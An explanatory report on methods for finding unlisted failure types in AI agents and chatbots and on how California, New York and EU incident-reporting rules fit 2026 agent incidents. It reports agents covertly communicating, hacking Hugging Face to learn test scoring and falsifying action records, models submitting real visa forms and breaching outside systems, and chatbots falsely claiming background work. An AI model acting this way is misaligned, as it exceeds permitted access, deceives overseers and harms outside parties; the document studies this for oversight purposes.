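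A change in how agents share information can also leave some failures without a category and make some categories irrelevant. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes teams in which each agent keeps its own private information. Some of their failures, including one called "undiscovered capability", have no MAST counterpart. Three MAST modes, including the loss of conversation history, require a shared process, so they cannot arise in such teams.

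Researchers sometimes record a poor fit between a failure and its category. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a group of agents forecasting a market settled on a midpoint to reach consensus. This matched no single MAST mode, and the closest was for agents that interpret the same target differently. A table of MAST counts would not show that the match was poor.

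### A separate list for each system

Cemri and colleagues, some of whom had worked on MAST, responded with AdaMAST, a program that reads the logs of one agent system and writes a list of failure categories for that system alone. It sorts the categories by what an engineer would change: the software around the agents, a particular agent's role, or the agents' knowledge of the subject. A physics agent, for example, might need a category for calculations that are consistent but break a physical law, and a general list would probably not include one.

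Before AdaMAST accepts a list of categories, four language models use it to label five runs set aside for testing. The list passes if the average agreement (kappa) between pairs of models reaches 0.75 for broad areas of failure and a coverage score reaches 0.70. If it fails, the program merges overlapping categories, adds missing ones or redraws unclear boundaries, then repeats the test on five more runs, for up to five rounds. The models discuss their labels, which probably makes agreement easier to reach. Cemri and colleagues state that passing shows only that annotators can apply the list consistently, not that its categories are correct.

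The test of correctness used TRAIL, a set of 117 agent logs that four software experts had labelled using 20 hand-made categories. A panel of language models labelled the same logs twice, once with the hand-made list and once with a list from AdaMAST. Agreement with the experts on broad areas of failure was 0.516 with the hand-made list and 0.682 with AdaMAST's. The higher score for AdaMAST's list is surprising because the experts had used the hand-made one. AdaMAST's definitions may be easier for a model to apply. Because the experts' labels were the standard, finding a failure that they had overlooked, or that fit none of their 20 categories, could not improve either score.

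A more practical test is whether the categories help agents perform better. In one experiment, a program repeatedly diagnosed an agent system's failures on mathematics and physics problems and then rewrote the system. In two others, software-repair agents stopped at set points to check their recent work for the listed failures.

| Test | No category list | MAST | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (655 problems) | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
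| Claude Code (150 sessions) | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| SWE-agent (50 tasks) | 60% | 68% | 70% |

The agents did best with AdaMAST in all three tests, but a good part of the improvement came from having any list at all. For SWE-agent, MAST added eight percentage points over free-text reflection, and AdaMAST added two more, or one task out of 50. In the Claude Code test, the fixed list accounts for about half the gain. The OlympiadBench and SWE-agent results come from single runs, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. An organisation without a list could reasonably start with MAST and add its own categories later.

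The lists of failure categories for different subjects had little in common. Cemri and colleagues measured overlap as the number of categories two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average across six subjects was 0.14, the same as for two lists of 20 categories that share five. When the researchers matched the categories to broader families of failure, the overlap rose to 0.50. The agents seem to fail in broadly similar ways, although some of the differences in detail may come from how a model happened to name and divide the failures.

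### Categories that fit but are too broad

In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied failures that a fixed list covered only under very general labels. Their program builds tasks for an agent, each in its own working environment. It checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails, and a separate agent reviews the instructions and scoring. When the agent under test fails, a language model uses the log to explain the error. The program then groups failures with similar causes and writes a description of each group.

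The program collected 1,244 explained failures from 347 generated environments and 22 combinations of models and supporting software, and produced 536 descriptions. The researchers compared its groups with eight fixed categories on a subset of 961 failures. The category "incomplete" held 264 of these failures (27.5%), which came from 163 of the program's groups. Some of these agents had planned an action but not taken it, while others had done the research or calculation but never saved the file.

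"Incomplete" is a correct label for all these failures, so an annotator would have no reason to choose "other" or to misfile them. A category can therefore be too broad even when nothing is filed under "other". To find such a category, someone has to compare the failures under a single label and ask whether the same correction would prevent them all. If it would not, splitting the category solves the problem. Failures that fit no definition on the list, such as the faults in outside services that MAST has no category for, show that a category is missing, and splitting the existing ones would not help.

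Splitting can also go too far. The 1,244 failures ended up in 565 groups, about two per group, and only 27 groups contained failures from more than one of the 22 combinations. The number of groups also depends heavily on a setting for how similar the members must be. With a much stricter setting, only 38 of 665 groups held more than one failure. The 536 descriptions are therefore not 536 established kinds of failure, and no annotator could choose from a list that long.

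The descriptions were fairly accurate. Two people examined 30 failures, each paired with its own description and with a similar one from another group. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the failures' own descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the others.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether an error would recur on new tasks. For example, if an agent calculated a total but never saved it as a spreadsheet, the program might give it a database task that required a different kind of file. The researchers began these tests for 119 explanations and completed at least three new tasks for 94 of them. The same error recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks for only 20 explanations, and in none of the tasks for 48. An explanation based on one log can therefore be accurate about that run without describing what the agent usually does.

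### Conditions for adding a category

A company that already has a list of failure categories may prefer to keep it and let a model suggest additions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) did this with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, so its evidence was users' accounts of what agents had done rather than logs. It studied delegation failures, in which an agent handles a task in a way the user did not expect or want. The definition excludes service outages and problems the agent was unable to solve.

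The researchers wrote their initial list from 120 posts, 15 from each community. They gave a language model the definition, the list with examples, and the rules for what to exclude, and told it to look for failures that the list did not cover. One author, with advice from the others, reviewed every suggestion to decide whether it was a distinct and meaningful category. The researchers repeated this process on larger samples, including one of 16,350 posts, until a round produced nothing new. This added six categories, for a total of 23.

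The most common failure in the posts was an agent that kept running without making progress, which made up 15.4% of reported failures. Ignoring an explicit instruction came next, at 13.0%. These percentages cover only the failures people chose to post about, and the classifier that counted them missed about a third of the labels that human annotators assigned in a test.

A round with no new suggestions is a form of saturation, and it shows only that this model, with these instructions, found nothing else in the posts. It can't reveal failures that users did not notice, which may be among the most severe. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the categories to 73 regular users of agents, the categories that the users rated as most severe also tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice.

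The same study shows why an organisation should not rely on asking users what has gone wrong. When participants described a failure they remembered before seeing any categories, their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. After they read specific scenarios, every category had at least one participant who reported experiencing it. Thirteen of 16 people said they had encountered excessive flattery or apology from an agent, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The scenarios may have led some people to recognise an experience too readily, but the gap resembles the one in the car experiments, where people underestimated causes that were not shown on the diagram.

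Li, Bahsoon and Chen set a stricter condition when they extended their list with failures from GitHub. They added a type only if several records showed the same mechanism and no existing type could describe it. They merged labels that referred to the same mechanism, and split a label if its failures differed in cause, warning signs or remedy. After each change, they rechecked the records they had already labelled.

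Requiring several examples before adding a category keeps accidents and labelling mistakes off the list, but it also delays a category for a failure that has happened once and done serious harm. A company could keep such cases in a separate file, with their full descriptions, and search new logs for anything similar. Otherwise, a second case may go under the nearest existing label before anyone connects it with the first.

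It also matters who sees the proposed categories. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to label each of 1,821 agent runs, and the models could propose a new failure mode when none fitted. A human expert settled conflicts over failures that either model marked as important. This saves a great deal of human work, but if both models give an unlisted failure the same wrong label, the expert has no conflict to settle.

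### Objections to lists that models write

A model told to find new categories may offer an old one under a different name. Merging near-duplicates can fix this, but it can also remove useful distinctions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collected more than sixty named categories from 27 papers and reduced them to six clusters. It merged calls to nonexistent functions with making the wrong number of function calls, because both involve choosing the right tool. An engineer might want to keep these separate, since software can easily reject a nonexistent function name, but checking whether a valid call was necessary is harder.

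Programs can also merge too many failures by following chains of resemblance. If one failure resembles a second, and the second resembles a third, a program may group all three even though the first and third have little in common. When the ProbeAgent researchers removed a safeguard against this, the number of groups for 961 failures fell from 505 to 23, and one group held 650 failures. Agreement between the descriptions and a judge model fell from 91.8% to 78.0% on failures that the program had not used to write them. A group of 650 unrelated failures is worse than near-duplicate groups because the counts no longer show the differences between the failures.

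Another objection is that models can agree with each other and still be wrong, since they may all miss the same things. Using different models helps somewhat. On the TRAIL logs, a panel of models from several families had a kappa of 0.682 with the human experts, compared with 0.625 for four copies of one model. Models also often disagree. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judge models with the same inputs and definitions sometimes gave different detailed causes for a failure.

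For Albayaydh and colleagues, the better evidence is that separate research teams with different annotators arrived at overlapping categories. That is reasonable, although teams that read the same papers and test similar agents are not fully independent. ProbeAgent's new tasks are a more demanding test because the explanation has to predict what the agent will do next. They also take more resources, and half of the 239 explanations the researchers planned to test never reached that stage.

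Finally, a list that keeps changing makes it hard to tell whether a system is improving. During AdaMAST's work on OlympiadBench, 12 of the 28 categories in use partway through had stopped appearing by the 92nd round of changes. That looks like progress, but a company that rebuilt its list from only the latest logs would lose those 12 categories and might not notice if the failures came back. Annotators should still be able to use retired categories. The company can also report totals for a few broad groups that do not change, such as AdaMAST's three points of intervention, and revise the detailed categories within them.

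If the company relabels its old logs under the new list, as the airline could with its saved conversations, it needs to use the same judge model for the old and new runs. Otherwise a category could appear to grow only because the new judge applies it more freely.

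## Searching chatbot conversations for problems nobody specified

Most of the agent studies began with runs known to have failed, but a company with a popular chatbot has millions of conversations and usually doesn't know which went wrong. It can look for a sign of trouble, such as an unhappy user, or group similar conversations and check whether any group looks strange. OpenAI has tried the first approach and Anthropic the second.

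### Conversations in which the user's mood gets worse

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Without a list of failures to look for, a judge model searched for conversations in which the user became more upset, frustrated or discouraged. It then considered whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could have caused the change, explained any problem it found and quoted the evidence. Finally, models grouped the explanations by theme.

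In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do so. The user waited for hours and asked it to go faster, and ChatGPT eventually admitted that it could not do the work. The judge inferred that the promises were false because ChatGPT had contradicted itself about its progress.

In another conversation, ChatGPT asked whether the user wanted the next step, instead of taking it, in eight consecutive turns, and the user told it to stop. One such question would have been harmless, so an annotator who labelled each reply separately would probably have found nothing wrong.

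Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. That makes them a good place to start looking, but most violations could still be elsewhere. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 4% of these contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. There would be 400 violations in the first group and 1,800 in the second. Searching only the first group would miss 82% of the violations, and 9,600 of the conversations searched would contain none.

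Sheahan also tested the judges on a mixture of harmless and problematic conversations that human experts had rated for severity. GPT-5 did better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and o3 did better than the still older o1, both at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at rating their severity. Newer models would probably do better. In a separate check, the judges detected that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o, a difference users had already complained about on social media. This shows that the method can find a real difference without anyone specifying it in advance, but it doesn't show that the method can find one that everybody has missed.

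### Unexpected cases and unlisted types

The "unknown" in Sheahan's title could mean an unexpected case of a failure already on a list, or a type of failure on no list. Finding the first is useful because it shows where a known problem occurs, but only finding the second improves coverage.

Sheahan compares seven example conversations with OpenAI's rules. Five broke the Model Spec, including the one about background work, which violated the rule against lying. The repeated question was a borderline violation of a rule against redundant text. In the seventh, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card. This probably did not break the Model Spec, but it helped the user break OpenAI's usage policy. All seven fell at least partly under an existing rule.

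However, a rule against lying is as broad as the category "incomplete" was for agent failures. It covers a chatbot's false promise to work in the background, but an engineer who sees only a count of lies would not know to look for such promises. The search can therefore help split a broad category even when it finds nothing outside the rules.

By July 2026, OpenAI had a specific category for each of the two problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 categories, including "claims background work" and "confirmation hacking", which means asking for needless confirmation instead of finishing a task. Its misalignment categories were slightly refined versions of ones OpenAI published in December 2025, so the company may well have had names for both problems before Sheahan's article appeared.

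Williams and colleagues looked for new types of problem before a model's release. They took real conversations with an older model, deleted everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched these replies for unfamiliar problems. The researchers would then add any important new type to the list, settle the definitions, and use them to measure how common each problem was before and after release.

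The best example of an unlisted type of failure is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The audit would have caught this before release, but Williams and colleagues tested that after release, when they already knew about the problem. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, so the result is little evidence of whether the audit would catch rarer failures.

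For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no type of failure outside their 20 categories. They had calculated that the audit should detect any new type that occurred in at least 0.003% of the sample (about 20 times). But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a type that appears ten times or more. Apart from calculator hacking, there is little evidence for that assumption, and a failure that the audit can't recognise could appear thousands of times without being counted.

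Once a problem has a category, the company can at least check its predictions.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts for the first two were reasonably close, but calculator hacking tripled when it was forecast to almost disappear. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT. They could forecast calculator hacking only because they had a category for it.

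### Failures that don't upset anyone

Like thumbs ratings, a search for unhappy users will tend to miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery, and failures they don't notice. For example, a user who gets the right answer to a sum has no reason to complain that the model only pretended to search for it.

Some users are pleased because the model has broken a rule. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that people tended to praise a chatbot when it complied with an improper request. OpenAI noticed the gift-card conversation only because the user's messages to the other person described their own distress, which the judge classified as a worsening mood. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". A swindler who made the same request without expressing distress might have gone unnoticed.

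Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users fail to react when something goes wrong. They called a failure invisible if the user gave no overt sign of it. They studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their chats.

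To write the annotation guide, the two researchers explored the data, each reviewed 100 conversations by hand, and identified eight patterns of invisible failure. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then labelled 1,000 conversations, compared their disagreements and refined the guide under the researchers' supervision. In the final procedure, models first tagged each turn with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". The annotating model then chose the labels based on a short report of these signals, without seeing the conversation.

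In a test on 10,000 conversations, Opus and GPT-5.4 used reports on the conversations to judge whether each one contained a failure and whether the failure was visible. They agreed with a kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.62 when they read the conversations instead. Potts and Sudhof chose the reports for this reason, but two annotators who read the same summary will agree more often even if the summary is wrong. Kappa for the "factual error" signal was 0.49, so the models may have agreed more about what followed from an error than about whether there was one.

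Opus found failures in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. It labelled 79% of these invisible, 12% visible and 9% a mix. But 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user, who therefore could not react to the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. This is probably the better estimate of how often users stay silent when they could have objected, and it is still high enough to make complaints a poor measure of failure.

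Three patterns were especially common:

- In a "walkaway", the most frequent pattern, the user leaves without getting what they needed or saying so.
- In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant.
- In a "confidence trap", it states something false with certainty and the user accepts it.

The first of these describes only how the conversation ended, so a company that counted walkaways would still have to find out what the chatbot did wrong. A satisfied user may also leave without another word, so the label depends heavily on the model's judgement that the answer was inadequate.

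The study's catch-all category, "mystery failure", appeared in only ten conversations. Potts and Sudhof take this as a sign that they have few blind spots. However, they instructed the annotating model to use the category sparingly and to prefer a specific pattern "if one fits even partially". A model that followed these instructions would assign unlisted failures to the nearest pattern, so the catch-all would stay small even if many types of failure were missing from the list.

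The conversations came from old models, so the researchers also had four newer ones answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, a large enough drop to be convincing. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that result was almost guaranteed because no users were there to react to the new answers.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

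Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) was an early system for finding patterns in a chatbot's conversations without having people read them or relying on users to react. One model summarises each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and another model names each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. For example, Clio put a request to caption a video about small businesses under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", within a larger group about digital marketing. Staff then explore the groups on a map. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

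Searching many conversations together can reveal a problem that no single conversation shows. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable, but the accounts were working together to generate spam, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected risks after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

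Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations about 20 known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy was lower, at 84%, partly because the models were evasive when writing or summarising such material. In a manual check of 200 real conversations, 96% of the summaries were accurate.

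These figures are good evidence that Clio can describe what people talk about, but weaker evidence that it can find something new, because the researchers gave it the correct top-level topics and tested whether it sorted its own smaller groups into them. The test included no conversations that fell outside the 20 topics.

The grouping also depends on what question the summary answers. If Clio summarises what the user asked for, it will group the conversation about background work with other requests for the same kind of document, and the false promises will be hidden. OpenAI's judges avoid this by grouping explanations of what went wrong, but they have to detect a failure before they can explain it.

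Clio's privacy protections also limit what it can report. Its models leave personal details out of the summaries, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains them. Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from Clio's output, gives the example of a minimum of 50 conversations. With that minimum, an unlisted failure that had happened 12 times would not appear in the report, however serious it was.

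For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues drop the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This gives up some privacy to find smaller groups. Clio is still unsuitable for finding a single extreme case, because it forms a group only when several conversations resemble each other.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

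Because many failures are rare, even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Confirmation hacking occurred in about 18 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. If a judge caught all of these but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other replies, reviewers would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find the 18 real cases.

Grouping helps if the false alarms are scattered, since the 18 real cases might form a group and the others would not. But judges and classifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes. Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers and found that they often flagged job applications, programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. Mistakes like these also form groups, which can look like new problems until somebody reads the conversations. Anthropic therefore did not suspend accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

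A user's unhappiness can also be a false alarm. *WildReward* (2026) reports that people often respond badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. These false alarms may be rare, since Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses, whether or not users were pleased. They would matter more if a company trained its model to avoid upsetting people, because the model could learn to stop refusing such requests. Sheahan says OpenAI uses sentiment only to decide which conversations to examine.

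Judges can also miss failures because they share the tendencies of the model they are judging. In the test of newer models, Opus 4.6 assessed its own answers as well as those of other models. If it had made a factual error because it had learned something false, it would probably have relied on the same false information when judging the answer.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had an OpenAI model judge answers from 15 models by four companies. They gave it no list of failures and asked whether it considered anything in each answer misaligned. Because the judge might have been "marking its own homework", they repeated the test with o3, and only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges could share a bias. Petri, a testing tool developed by Anthropic, provides a better check, and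 its results closely matched the order of 11 of the models. However, the overall rankings could match even if both companies' judges overlooked the same type of failure in every model.

Someone also has to decide whether a group of conversations is a failure. At Anthropic, safety staff review suspicious groups against the company's usage policy. OpenAI's researchers compare their findings with the Model Spec, and Sheahan hopes users' reactions will also reveal gaps in the spec. Sheahan and Carroll did not apply OpenAI's categories to other companies' models because companies disagree about what a chatbot should be allowed to say.

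The decision can be difficult even when the user is clearly annoyed. ChatGPT irritated one user by asking the same question eight times. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. Without asking what the user meant, ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. A category for needless questions has to define when a question is needed, or training against needless questions could make models more likely to skip necessary ones.

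## Reporting rules for AI incidents and the agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves which strange conversations count as failures, but legislators decide which failures a company must report to the government. Like any other category list, a legal definition of a reportable incident can leave failures out. Officials should hear about a failure within days if it fits the definition, but may never hear about it otherwise.

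California, New York and the European Union each wrote a top-down list of reportable incidents, based mainly on severe harm. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things nobody had told them to do, and few of these events clearly fit any of the three lists.

### What companies must report

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, names four kinds of "critical safety incident":

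- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

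A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Of the four kinds of incident, only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

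New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds. Its amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). The main difference is the deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislators negotiated this down to 72 hours, starting when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

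The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident". Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, sets out the four outcomes that qualify:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice that OpenAI and others signed in 2025 adds deadlines. A separate duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those listed in one of the Act's annexes, mostly does not apply until December 2027.

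| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Already in force |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who can change the list | State legislature | State legislature | EU legislators |

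None of these lists has a catch-all category. California requires its reporting form to cover why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer with a worrying event that fits none of the four kinds has no obvious way to report it there.

New York's law comes closest to having an open-ended clause. It lets a new state office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office might use this power to ask about less serious events, although the definition of an incident would stay the same. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report with any changes to the law that it recommends. California also requires an annual review, but only of which models and developers the law covers, not of the list of incidents.

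A failure can also be outside the law's scope even if it matches a category on the list. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. An agent built on a small, freely available model could do serious damage without triggering New York's reporting duty.

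The US federal government has published a much broader definition, but following it is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks an agent through prompt injection, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so this would not in itself be a control incident.

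### The agent incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 700 of these agents later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

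An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and used that. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems.

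An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June and reports that the government heard about it only in September.

The next table applies the wording of each list to the published facts. Only the last column describes what officials have said or done. The message board has its own row because, unlike the break-in, it affected nobody outside OpenAI.

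| Event | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, had it been in force | EU AI Act | Voluntary US definition | Official position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Yes | No ruling known |
| Hugging Face break-in | Doubtful | Doubtful | Disputed | Yes | EU AI Office is investigating |
| Visa applications | No | No | No | Probably | White House called it "unauthorized and fraudulent use"; no ruling known under these lists |
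| Medicare breach | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | No ruling known |

It is unclear whether the message board and the break-in fall under the deception category in the state laws. METR found that the agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. But a regulator would have to decide whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or only its automated scorer, and whether their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout has clearly met the states' definition.

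The EU case is harder to classify. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI may not have had to report it, since the break-in caused none of the four outcomes in the Act. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The investigation is therefore not an official finding that the break-in was a serious incident. It is also unclear whether the Act covers the visa applications and the Medicare breach, because it governs models offered in the EU and these events took place elsewhere.

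In another OpenAI case, agents posted messages to each other on several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki. Hennis infers from the Act's wording that this fell below the EU threshold for a serious incident, although OpenAI said afterwards that it needed to disclose more about misaligned behaviour.

### What harm thresholds leave out

These thresholds classify events by their results. The visa applications did almost no damage, but they showed that an agent might switch to a real system when its practice system failed. If the practice form had been for ordering medicine or transferring money, the same behaviour could have hurt someone. A law that requires death, injury or a very large loss would not record the behaviour until it had caused one of them.

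The resulting statistics could also be misleading. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If companies reported nothing for 2026, a reader might conclude that their agents had behaved well.

Earlier reporting would not have prevented every incident. The first message appeared on the main board on the evening of 8 July, and most of the board's active agents had joined the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. Even if the board had been reportable under New York's rule and OpenAI had noticed the first message at once, the company would still have been within the 72 hours allowed for reporting when the attack began. Only OpenAI's own monitoring could have worked quickly enough. A report might still have helped other companies check their own tests for the same weakness.

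### How companies disclosed the incidents

Companies often took months to disclose an incident, partly because they took months to discover it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later realised it had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

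A 72-hour deadline that runs from discovery would have made little difference to the January case, because the 72 hours would not have started until August. Companies that search hardest also have the most to report. Such a deadline therefore works well only if the law also requires companies to look for incidents.

The wider search did not settle what else Anthropic's models had done. In late September the company discovered the visa applications and several other incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these into four kinds of behaviour:

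- running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on access to data
- getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic considers these incidents much less severe than the earlier four, so they don't contradict the result of its search. The company's new categories are more useful to an engineer than the legal lists because they describe what the model did, while the lists mostly describe who suffered and how badly.

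Other disclosures came late, went to the wrong place or depended on outsiders. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

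The US government responded within days of hearing about the visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a White House task force as saying that notifying the government is "not optional". The task force wants companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not define an incident precisely or say what would happen to a company that failed to report one. According to Hoefer, it then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

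NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the day after that. They advise companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents before any occur, and to open a channel for outsiders to report them. They also call on companies to preserve evidence, investigate root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting the agents. Much of the detail is unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers and users among the areas for future work.

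Full investigations take longer than any of the legal deadlines allow. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators establish which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. METR expects this could take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower early investigations to make the basic facts public sooner. The California and New York laws already allow something similar, since a developer can file a short report and amend it later.

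### Narrow lists or near-miss reports

A narrow list of reportable incidents keeps the workload manageable. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month, and in one of every 10,000 the agent slightly exceeds its instructions. If the law required a report for each case, the company would file 1,000 a month. At an hour per report, reviewing them would take more than six full-time officials, who might overlook a serious incident among them.

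Companies also need to know when they are breaking the law. In New York, failing to report an incident can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The criterion "death or bodily injury" is fairly easy to apply, but the voluntary US definition depends on whether an action was "significant", which people could often reasonably disagree about. That vagueness matters more in a law with penalties than in advice. It would also make the totals of reported incidents hard to compare, because one company might report every blocked attempt to reach the internet while another reported none.

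Broad reporting duties could discourage honesty too. Hoefer warns that a candid report would be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor because it may reveal what engineers knew and when. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting.

The case for near-miss reporting is that serious accidents are too rare to reveal much about which safeguards work. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer argues that a collection of near-misses could show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm. It could also help officials recognise a new kind of failure. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has also recommended that reporting rules cover near-misses.

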